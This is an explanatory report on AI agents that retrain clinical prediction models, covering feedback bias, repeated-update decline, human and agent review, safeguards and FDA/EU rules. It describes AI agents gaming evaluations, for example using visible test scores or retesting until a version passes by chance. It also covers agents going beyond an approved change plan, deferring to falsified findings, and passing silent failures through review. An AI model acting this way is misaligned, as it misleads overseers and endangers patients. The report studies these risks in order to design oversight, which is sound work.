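Evidence from a model in hospital use suggests a smaller effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted patient deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the findings to simulate retraining. In the scenario closest to actual use, alerts saved about 10% of the patients concerned. The researchers estimated that the resulting bias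 would lower AUROC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but that the losses would accumulate.

This loss is much smaller than in the Boston simulation, even though this study assumed the alerts were twice as effective. The two studies used different patients, outcomes and assumptions, so the gap is hard to explain. The Toronto figure is probably the better guide for a similar ward model because it starts from observed alerts. But 100 alerts at one hospital are a small sample, and the retraining was simulated.

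### Correcting for the treatment

Removing the affected patients before retraining is one remedy, but it can introduce a new bias. Colacci and colleagues tested removing only patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, and found that it may help. In the ward example, this would remove 80 of the 100 flagged patients and leave the 20 who deteriorated. The retrained model could then learn that patients like these almost always deteriorate. Removing all 100 avoids this bias but leaves no new data on the patients who matter most.

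In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, removing patients or adding a variable to mark when clinicians had acted on a prediction mostly restored the area under the precision-recall curve, but not specificity. The published version of the study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, concludes that no single updating method seems to work everywhere.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, correct the monitoring scores instead. For precision, their formula is:

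true precision = observed precision − (model's effect on the event rate / share of patients flagged)

Suppose the 100 flagged patients come from a ward of 1,000, so the model flagged 10% of patients. Using the model prevented 20 events, which changed the event rate by −0.02. The corrected precision is 0.20 − (−0.02 / 0.10) = 0.40, which is the true precision.

It is hard to know how many events the model prevented, 20 in this example. The researchers estimate that number from how much the treatment lowers risk and how many more patients receive it since the model came into use. If a hospital believed that the treatment lowered risk by 10 percentage points instead of 20, it would calculate a precision of 30% and might still retrain a sound model. The method also assumes that the model makes one prediction per patient and influences clinicians only through its alerts. In simulations where the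 model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, observed precision was about 65% too low in relative terms, while the corrected precision was close to the true value.

Under the same assumptions, negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, needs no correction. It is calculated only from patients for whom the model gave no alert, so the model's alerts cannot have changed their treatment.

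Correcting the score can prevent an unnecessary retraining, but it does not fix the training labels, because it does not identify which of the 80 apparent false alarms were patients saved by treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss models that predict a patient's risk under a specified treatment, such as the risk if clinicians do nothing. Ideally, these models are trained on data from randomised trials. When trained on ordinary hospital records, they depend on strong assumptions about why some patients were treated and others weren't.

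A hospital could also get a direct answer by hiding the flags for a random group of patients and seeing what happens to them. Measuring a precision of 40% to within 10 percentage points would take about 92 patients with hidden flags. In the ward example, about 18 of them would deteriorate when a flag could have prevented it. Ansari and colleagues raise this harm as an ethical objection, which becomes stronger once the model is part of standard care.

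*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. It also shows that retraining a model on data it has influenced can sometimes improve the guarantees on how well it generalises.

### How approved updates can add up to a worse model

A model can also get worse over a series of updates that each passed a test, even if the labels are correct. Drug regulators call a version of this bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, the standard can drop a little each time.

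*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for models that classify whether patients have a disease. An update passed if a statistical test showed that it was better on either sensitivity or specificity and at most five percentage points worse on the other. Every test used newly collected cases. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

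The table shows the final sensitivity. Specificity was almost the same.

| Approval rule | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then vary |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on total errors | 0.778 | 0.799 |

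When each update was compared only with its predecessor, the model lost seven points in the first simulation. Comparing each update with the original model prevented most of that loss but failed in the second simulation, because a model that has improved a lot can then get much worse and still outperform the original. Only the strictest rule worked well in both simulations.

Repeated updates can also improve a model. When the simulated developer only retrained the same kind of model on a growing dataset, sensitivity rose from 0.574 to more than 0.95 under every rule that allowed updates. The strict rule relies on a better model staying better. When the ranking of the models kept changing over time, average sensitivity was 0.687 with the strict rule and 0.712 with no updates. The rule also cannot limit errors indefinitely without blocking many good updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest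 that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

### Testing every update on the same cases

If the same test set is used for every update, each accepted update makes it a little less trustworthy, because the accepted versions are partly those that happened to do well on those particular cases. Developers may be tempted to reuse a test set anyway because new labelled cases are expensive.

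Suppose an agent tests each update on the same 400 patients and keeps it if it classifies more of them correctly than the current version. Each update changes whether the model is right or wrong for about 20 of the 400 and lowers true accuracy by half a percentage point, which means two fewer patients classified correctly on average. The net change has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 patients, so roughly 29% of these harmful updates will look like improvements.

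After about 20 attempts, the agent will have accepted around six updates. True accuracy will have fallen by three percentage points, while the score on the test set will have risen by about five. This calculation assumes that each update affects different patients. In practice, successive versions tend to change the same cases, which would slow the process. But under this rule the measured score can never fall, so it can't show the loss of accuracy.

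This differs from choosing the best of many models at once because each accepted update becomes the starting point for the next. ReclAIm already scores a retrained model on the monitoring images that triggered the retraining. Reusing those images in every later cycle would create this situation.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) describes statistical procedures that allow some reuse of test data. They restrict the feedback to whether an update passed, which reveals less about the test cases than a score would, and divide the permitted error among the possible sequences of updates. The first protection fails if an agent can read the full results after every attempt. The simplest precaution is to collect new test cases regularly and keep the agent from seeing them.

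### What changes when an agent runs the loop

A model retrained on the same labels would have the same bias whether an agent or an engineer retrained it, because an agent does not change how clinicians react to predictions or how their decisions enter the record. The agent mostly makes retraining quicker and easier. Fine-tuning took ReclAIm five minutes on average, so once labels exist, a hospital could retrain every week instead of every year.

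More attempts mean more chances to approve a bad update. If each worse version has a 5% chance of passing the test, a team that proposes one a year for five years has a 23% chance of approving at least one. An agent that proposes one a week over the same period would get about 13 of 260 approved. More frequent updates need not be harmful if the tests account for the number of attempts, the system keeps old data and the new versions are usually better.

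Fewer people may also be involved when an agent does the retraining. Someone who works on the ward might realise that alerts look less accurate because the new treatment is preventing the events they predict. A monitoring tool that only compares predictions with a file of labels, as ReclAIm's does, cannot tell a prevented event from a false alarm. To do so, the agent would need a record of which predictions clinicians saw, when they saw them and what they did next. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals start tracking this immediately. An agent could then check the record before every retraining, which people may not have time to do.

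ReclAIm's experiments retrained each model at most once, and the studies by Adam, Vaid, Feng and Colacci simulated repeated updates without agents. Their figures may not apply to an agent system running many cycles in a hospital, and they don't show that such a system is safe there. Even long field studies may not answer the question. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment, but the models did not change during that time.

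## Who or what can catch the errors before patients are affected?

Tzanis and colleagues present agent systems as model-building tools for scientific staff with little or no programming expertise, but they also call expert oversight of language models indispensable in radiology. These aims conflict because most of the errors in the eye study by Wu and colleagues were visible only in the code, and a doctor who could spot an unwanted variable in a statistical formula could probably have written the formula.

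The experts in that study compared each run's results with published reference values, then read the code behind the runs that differed. A hospital building a new model has no such values, so its reviewer would have to read all of the code or guess where to look. Wu and colleagues call the time spent checking code line by line a "verification time-tax", and it could cancel much of the time an agent saves.

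### What a reviewer can see

| What the reviewer gets | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary | A conclusion that contradicts medical knowledge | Mistakes in the results it describes, and reruns it leaves out |
| Scores | A useless model, or a poor balance of missed cases and false alarms | Patient overlap, which raises scores, and wrongly excluded patients |
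| Plots | Predicted risks that are too high, or outlines in the wrong place | A wrong formula that barely moves the plotted curve |
| Execution trace | Changed settings, crashes, wrong files and odd row counts | Faults inside a tool or script |
| Code | Wrong limits, extra variables, or a split by image instead of by patient | Wrong labels, and patients who do not represent those at the hospital |

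Clinicians can check for some coding errors without reading the code, but it is hard to know which questions to ask. In the eye study, where the agent left out eyes exactly at a limit, a reviewer could have asked how many such eyes there were and whether the analysis included them. Wu and colleagues recommend stating such limits explicitly in the plan and checking row counts in the log.

### How well people find errors in AI analyses

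Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested a very similar business situation. Ten marketing and sales professionals, none of whom had worked in programming or data science, reviewed eight analyses of a television company's sales, for which a language model had written and run the code. The participants saw only a plain-language account of the methods and results, which the researchers had edited to match the code.

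Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants had to restate its method in their own words. The best three participants earned a bonus worth 75% of the basic fee. Even so, they found no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to a bad decision. For example, one request was to find out how sales would respond to prices between $800 and $1,200, and five of the ten participants noticed that the program tested only $1,000.

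They were better at spotting a faulty step than a missing one. Nobody named the variables that the first analysis should have included. A clinical reviewer would probably have the same trouble noticing that a program had left out some patients.

Virk and Liu then gave 18 other professionals new analyses set out in clearly separated steps. Eight of the nine who saw a price-range error in this format noticed it, compared with four of the nine who saw it with two alternative methods listed for each step. The alternatives seemed to help on four other tasks. The groups are so small that these differences could be due to chance.

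*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two larger experiments on a display that links each claim to the steps behind it. A panel shows, for instance, which records the program selected, how many there were and what it calculated from them. Each experiment had 90 participants whose work involved data analysis, 30 per display. They rated ten statements about online shopping from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). In the second experiment, four statements were wrong. Two misreported a number, and two came from an analysis that had skipped a selection step, such as limiting the data to one age group.

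| Display | Mean rating of correct statements | Mean rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statement with code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Statement with linked steps, errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without supporting information, people could not tell which statements were wrong. Seeing code made them doubtful, but on average they still did not reject the wrong statements. The red marks worked very well, but the researchers had placed them all correctly. The experiment therefore shows that people believe accurate warnings, but not whether they would find an error in the linked steps without a warning or resist a false one.

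Explanations written by a language model can make people worse at catching errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI answers about a document were correct. Retrieved passages and AI-written explanations both saved time compared with searching the whole document, but the explanations also made people rely more on the answers and detect fewer of the wrong ones. An agent's summary of a model it built could easily have the same effect.

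People may also check very little, even when they are sceptical. Novices who made charts with ChatGPT in *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) voiced doubts about its accuracy, but the researchers recorded only three attempts to verify the data. Many participants trusted a chart because it looked clear.

### When clinicians accept a wrong answer

Unlike these reviewers, clinicians know the subject, but they are still prone to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information.

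The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

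Recent studies in pathology found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts first estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample and then saw AI advice. They changed their answer to match the advice in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

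*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Of those 120, 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The mammography experiment used an AI with a far higher error rate and deliberately built up readers' trust in it first, so its figures are probably too pessimistic for a good product in routine use.

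Approving a clinical model may be harder than judging a single case, and a mistaken approval affects every later patient. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the mammogram again, but someone approving a model has no comparable way to check that its training data were sound. Automation bias increases as an answer becomes harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

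The obvious remedies have mixed results. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* committed to an estimate before they saw the advice, but still abandoned correct answers. Explaining predictions to clinicians is also unreliable. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

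Training is more promising, but the evidence is indirect. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a language model when they are also trained in AI. That work was about diagnosis, so it may not apply to people who approve models. For them, the best-supported change is a display that highlights a specific inconsistency, but another person or program must find the inconsistency first.

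### TissueLab: corrections that retrain the model

TissueLab, the system described in *A co-evolving agentic AI system for medical imaging analysis*, has clinicians check individual predictions, which suits their expertise better than checking code. A pathologist opens a tissue slide on which the system has labelled each cell as, for example, tumour or normal, and corrects some of the labels. The system trains a small classifier on the corrected labels and shows the new predictions on the slide, where the pathologist can correct more cells.

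The large imaging model that supplies the features of each cell can stay fixed, which is why an update takes minutes or less. The small classifier's new settings, θ*, are those that minimise its total error on the corrected examples:

θ* = arg min Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is a cell, yᵢ is the clinician's label, f_θ is the classifier and ℓ measures the error. The sum includes only labelled cells, so a mistake in a part of the slide that nobody inspected has no effect on training.

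On a colon cancer slide, accuracy in identifying tumour cells rose from near zero to 82.1% after five minutes of corrections and to 94.9% after 30. On a prostate slide, accuracy in measuring the ratio of tumour cells to normal duct cells rose from 3.9% to more than 90% in two minutes and eventually reached 99.8%. The test checked accuracy against gene-activity measurements, so it did not depend on the opinion of the pathologist who made the corrections.

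These results show that a clinician can adapt a classifier to a slide very quickly, but not that the classifier works on the next patient, because the test used one slide per cancer and apparently measured accuracy on the slide the pathologist had corrected. The prostate figure is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because errors in a ratio can cancel out. If a slide has 1,000 tumour cells and 1,000 duct cells, and the classifier mislabels 200 of each as the other, the ratio is still correct even though 20% of the cells are mislabelled.

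TissueLab also lets clinicians reject a whole model. In a chest radiograph test, negative feedback made the system switch to another model from a pool, and mean AUROC over 14 conditions rose from 0.696 to 0.828. The paper cites a different published model for each score, so the gain probably came from replacing a weaker model with a stronger one.

Clinicians can correct errors that they can see in an image, such as a mislabelled cell or a misplaced outline. Correcting images does not reveal that the slides came from unrepresentative patients, that a predicted risk of 20% should be 10%, or that one patient appears in both the training and test sets. If the pathologist is wrong about a type of cell, the classifier learns the mistake, which can then reach other users because TissueLab lets people share classifiers. A simple precaution would be to keep some corrected slides out of training and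 test every update on them before sharing it.

### Do agents check one another?

Some developers expect a team of agents to catch its own mistakes. *ReclAIm* argues that coordination between agents "enables implicit error checking" and lets the system recover by calling an agent again with new constraints. But none of its four agents is assigned to audit the others.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on tasks that included building a clinical model. The agents received 400 synthetic intensive-care records and had to write a program that decides whether to treat each patient for sepsis. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The researchers ran most combinations of language model and team design about 30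 times.

The instructions set the goals of finding at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the first goal meant treating at least 27. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

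The teams' programs were less sensitive than the single agents'. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's program had a sensitivity 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means it missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 cases. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

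The researchers also tried several ways of organising the team. The gains below are averages over the five language models.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity compared with the basic team |
|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 points |
| Team with a group chat | +13 points |
| Team with a written safety document | +15 points |
| Team with one agent responsible for safety | +26 points |
| Team with both the document and the safety lead | +32 points |

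Review did not reliably help, whether it was done by dedicated reviewers, by coders reviewing one another, or by the project manager. Even telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not close the gap. Unlike a reviewer, the safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it.

The main reason seems to be diffusion of responsibility. Agents that each wrote one part were less likely than a single agent to run the complete program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours statistically, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. This does not prove that the behaviours caused the difference, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them, and the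 language model that identified them from the logs already knew how each run had ended.

This experiment undermines the assumption that having several agents provides a check, but it does not directly refute *ReclAIm*, whose agents call fixed tools instead of each writing part of a program. Low sensitivity in the sepsis task was also partly a choice between impossible goals, and all five models predate Opus 5.5. In the M3Builder test, a team completed about twice as many runs as a single agent, so dividing the work may help agents finish a job while making them less likely to examine the result.

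A checking agent can also defer to a false claim. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, challenged imaging agents with false findings after the agents had stated a position. How far they deferred depended on the finding's claimed source. A checking agent should therefore probably not be told whether a result comes from a senior doctor or another agent.

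Using a language model to read the logs would help, but a single model will not find every error. *Omokage* (2026) used Claude Code and Codex separately to list errors in 179 sessions of agents programming graphics processors. Claude Code listed 3,135 errors and Codex listed 3,683, but only 2,213 could be matched between the two lists. Both found that Sonnet 5.5 ignored or failed to notice just 2% of the performance errors in its own work, and that the smaller Haiku 4.5 missed or ignored the highest share of the Claude models tested. A hospital that switches to a cheaper model could therefore lose some of the agent's own error checking.

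### Software safeguards

The most basic automatic check, whether the program runs, is a weak one. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), 18 of the 87 answers from programs that ran were wrong even under the best conditions. Adding more layers of checks catches more errors. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) put agent runs through four levels of checks. The last two levels flagged 252 runs that had passed the first two, and people confirmed 170 of them as silent failures. Someone still has to review what the software flags, because the other 82 were not confirmed.

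**Fixed tools** reduce the amount of new code to check. Once an engineer has reviewed a training script, later reviewers need to check only the settings and data for each run. *ReclAIm* credits its strictly defined tools with reducing the risk of hallucination. The agents can still choose bad settings, as Tzanis and Klontzas found with locally run models, and a fault in a tool affects every model that uses it.

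**A test set that the agent cannot read** has stronger experimental support, because The AI Scientist v2 used visible test scores to guide its choices in an experiment. The safeguard fails if the agent also divides the data and puts the same patients in both the training and test sets, so someone else should set aside the test patients before the agent starts.

A separate evaluator can be a person, another agent (as in AMID, where its benefit is still unmeasured) or an ordinary script. For many checks a script is better because its results don't depend on how the agent describes its work. It can count patients who appear in both the training and test sets, list variables recorded after the prediction time, and recalculate every score from the saved predictions.

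**Versioning and rollback** limit the damage from an error that gets through. The hospital needs to save the model together with its data, code, settings and classification threshold, since the weights alone may not reproduce its behaviour. Rollback also depends on someone noticing the problem. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production agent system in which a person looking at the output discovered 70% of the recorded silent failures, despite extensive automated checks. That figure comes from one system with an unusually attentive operator, and it excludes errors that nobody found.

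**A silent trial**, which runs the new model beside the old one, can expose a wrong image format, a missing data feed or a sudden rise in the number of flagged patients. Clinicians do not see the new predictions during the trial, so some risk remains when the hospital switches the model on.

### One release, from data to deployment

*ReclAIm* says people should approve updates and judge performance afterwards, but does not specify who should sign off or what information they should see. The hypothetical sequence below shows how a hospital could organise these checks. It begins when an agent proposes to retrain a pneumonia model after the emergency department buys a new scanner.

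| Approval point | Who signs | What they must see | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reason for retraining | Lead radiologist | Recent errors, and the old model's score on its original test images | An unexplained software or image fault |
| 2. Patients and labels | Data manager, statistician and a radiologist | Counts at every selection step, patient overlap, and a sample of reread images | Any overlap, a count that does not match, or too many wrong labels |
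| 3. Training run | An engineer who did not set it up | Changes to code and settings, with the execution trace | A missing record or an unexplained change |
| 4. Hidden test | Statistician who holds the labels | Both models' results on the same patients, including calibration and subgroups | A result outside limits set beforehand |
| 5. Silent trial | Lead radiologist and IT lead | Disagreements between the models, failed images and number of flags | A new type of serious error, or an unreliable data feed |
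| 6. Switching on | Senior doctor responsible for patient safety | All earlier approvals, and a successful rollback rehearsal | A missing signature or failed rehearsal |

At the first point, the old model still performs well on its original test images, so the software is probably working. The new scanner's images are darker, and the hospital cannot reliably correct them before they reach the model, so the radiologist approves retraining.

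The agent then selects 5,940 radiographs, but the data manager's query finds 6,000. The agent's code selected patients "over 18", so it missed 60 radiographs from patients aged exactly 18. Work stops until the agent corrects this. The radiologist then rereads 100 randomly chosen images and finds no wrong labels, though the error rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

The engineer sees in the trace that the agent reduced the batch size when the computer ran out of memory. The change looks acceptable, so the engineer records it and approves the run. A hospital without such an engineer would need outside help with this review. The review is short when the agent uses fixed tools, but someone still has to understand the settings.

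The hidden test contains 400 patients with pneumonia. The old model finds 320 of them and the new one finds 340, so recall rises from 80% to 85%. The new model finds 36 patients the old one missed but misses 16 the old one found. The gain of five percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 8.5 points, which seems to be a good reason to proceed.

However, the statistician sees that 14 of the 16 newly missed patients had their radiographs taken on the old scanner, although it took only half of the images. The model has probably lost some of its earlier accuracy on images from that scanner, which the hospital still uses, so the release stops despite the better overall score. The agent retrains the model on images from both scanners, and the engineer checks the new run. The new version then passes the statistician's test, which uses new patients because the first test has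 already influenced the design.

During a four-week silent trial, both models classify 2,000 new radiographs and disagree on 120. Two radiologists read those 120 without knowing which model flagged them. Reading only the disagreements saves a lot of work but misses mistakes that both models make, so the radiologists also read 100 of the 1,880 images on which the models agree. Even if they find no errors in this sample, up to about 56 of the 1,880 could be wrong.

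Before the final sign-off on the new model, the IT lead restores the old model and confirms that it reproduces its saved predictions on a fixed set of images. The hospital also names a radiologist on each shift who can switch off the new model without waiting for a committee.

Fine-tuning takes minutes, but this release needs at least six people and more than a month. The hospital could make later updates faster by keeping the same approved tools and selection rules. It would still need new test patients each time, so how often it can retrain safely depends more on the supply of reliable labels than on the agent's speed.

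## What do the rules require when an agent changes a clinical model?

Software intended to help diagnose or treat patients generally counts as a medical device in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, whether an engineer or an agent trained it. As of December 2026, none of the three had binding rules specifically for agents that build or retrain such software. Manufacturers and hospitals therefore have to work out how the general rules on changing a device apply when an agent makes the change.

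Research prototypes are mostly exempt. Tzanis and colleagues explain that in the United States developers can label an agent system "For Research Use Only". In Europe, a system used only for scientific investigation needs ethics approval and must follow national rules, but does not need a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. The exemption covers experiments on archived images, such as ReclAIm's, but not a model whose results guide a patient's care.

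### The US predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer must generally apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily be such a change. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids repeated applications, because the manufacturer describes future changes in advance and the FDA authorises them together with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The details below come from the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, the FDA's August 2025 reissue, keeps the same three parts:

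- **The description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device must reach. It also covers how often updates will happen, whether all sites get the same update, and whether software or a person puts it into use.
- **The modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it.
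- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

The FDA recommends that a predetermined change control plan include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, supporting more scanner models, and improving performance in a subgroup of the patients already covered. A new intended use can never be part of the plan, and neither can most changes to the patients or conditions the device is meant for.

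One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that flags chest radiographs showing a misplaced feeding tube. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it for higher sensitivity and extend it to more X-ray machines. The manufacturer then uses the same images to train a pneumothorax detector, which turns out to be just as accurate. The detector still needs a new application because the plan did not cover pneumothorax. An agent could easily go beyond the plan in the same way if a user typed "see what else you can detect in these images".

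Even a change listed in the manufacturer's plan needs a new application if the manufacturer carries it out differently from the plan. For example, if a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer), the plan no longer covers the update.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which should catch the slow decline that Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated. It also recommends hiding test cases from developers and generally drawing them from several sites that supplied no training data. If a manufacturer wants to reuse test cases, the FDA asks how it will prevent developers from learning too much about them.

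The plan should also state that if a version fails a test and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release that version. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. With an agent, the number of attempts needs a limit, because the agent could otherwise attribute every failure to an unrelated cause and keep testing until a version passed by chance.

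### Could an agent choose the retraining run?

The FDA guidance does not mention language-model agents, but it covers updates that software makes automatically. The FDA will consider plans for such updates but notes that they add complexity. It suggests setting clear limits on what the software may change and discussing the plan with FDA staff early. Possible triggers for retraining include a certain amount of new data, observed drift or a fixed date. The guidance therefore does not, in principle, exclude an agent that detects drift and starts retraining.

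Whether an agent may choose the retraining method is harder to settle. The guidance fits a strict reading better, in which the manufacturer must specify the method in advance, because it calls for a step-by-step protocol and a justification for each change to the network's design. On a more permissive reading, the agent may produce a new version by any method, as long as that version passes the tests in the protocol.

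An agent with fixed tools could meet the stricter standard. The plan would list the permitted tool, the fine-tuning strategy and a range for each setting, and ordinary code would block everything else. For example, ReclAIm's agent reduced the batch size when it ran out of graphics memory. That change would have departed from the plan unless the permitted range included the smaller batch size.

Agents that write a new training program each time, such as AMID's, are a poor fit for the plan because it would not include the method they use. Having a person approve the release would not change that. A manufacturer could still use such an agent to develop a better model and then apply for authorisation in the usual way.

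### FDA work on monitoring and agents

The FDA has asked for advice on both subjects but has not yet set new requirements. In September 2025, it invited comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which includes questions about monitoring after release. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper also discusses agents. Some agentic systems may be devices and others may not, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) by the law firm Covington.

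The FDA's discussion paper suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The scale for independence runs from giving information to acting fully autonomously, as the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains. An agent that maintains clinical models is hard to place on these scales because it may act very independently but produces no output about any individual patient. Its mistakes reach patients, possibly thousands of them, through the model it changes, so it would be sensible to rate its risk at least as high as that model's.

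The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing views, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS's *GenAI*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but opposes applying them to software that does not meet the legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). A company that sells a model-building agent could argue that its product falls outside that definition. AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, so firmer advice may follow (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

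### The European Union: two laws and a delay

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to clinical models. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need this assessment.

Amendments to the AI Act, which were in force by late July 2026 according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), have postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Medical devices belong to the second group. But the Act's stand-alone list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a triage model may have to comply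 by the earlier date.

The delay covers the sections that define high-risk systems and set their main requirements. Four provisions will matter most when an agent retrains a model:

- **Article 14, human oversight.** People must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias.
- **Article 15, accuracy and robustness.** If a system continues to learn in use, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become the input for later learning. This is the feedback loop in which a model's own mistakes become its training labels.
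- **Article 43, conformity assessment.** A substantial modification requires a new assessment.
- **Article 72, post-market monitoring.** The provider, roughly the AI Act's term for the manufacturer, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan.

Article 14 concerns oversight while a system is in use, and its wording is ambiguous about retraining. On a narrow reading, a hospital complies if radiologists can override the pneumonia model's results, even if nobody approves its updates. On a broader reading, an agent that can replace the model is part of the high-risk system, so people must be able to oversee and stop the agent too. The broader reading fits the article's purpose better, because a radiologist who sees one image at a time cannot tell that last night's update made the model worse. Tzanis and colleagues note that the Act does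 not directly discuss agentic AI.

Article 72 requires the provider to use monitoring data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, so a file of monthly accuracy scores would not be enough by itself. The article does not require retraining when performance falls, and the provider could recalibrate or withdraw the model instead.

The Act treats planned changes much as the FDA does. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 explicitly excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. Whether a model that an agent fine-tunes every few months "continues to learn" is debatable, but the answer may not matter much, because the general definition also excludes planned changes.

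Under device law, a manufacturer must also tell its notified body about substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices, and for some higher-risk devices it needs approval for any change that could affect safety. A planned update could therefore avoid a new assessment under the AI Act but still need approval under device law. The AI Omnibus amendments clarify how the AI Act interacts with sector-specific rules, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law, which would change how these articles apply.

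### Models made and used in one hospital

An EU hospital that builds a pneumonia model for its own patients may not need a CE mark. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself, on several conditions:

- The hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
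- It documents why no equivalent device on the market meets the needs of its patients at the appropriate level of performance.
- It keeps records of the design, manufacturing process, performance and intended purpose, and makes every device according to them.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and confirms that it meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, or explains any exceptions.
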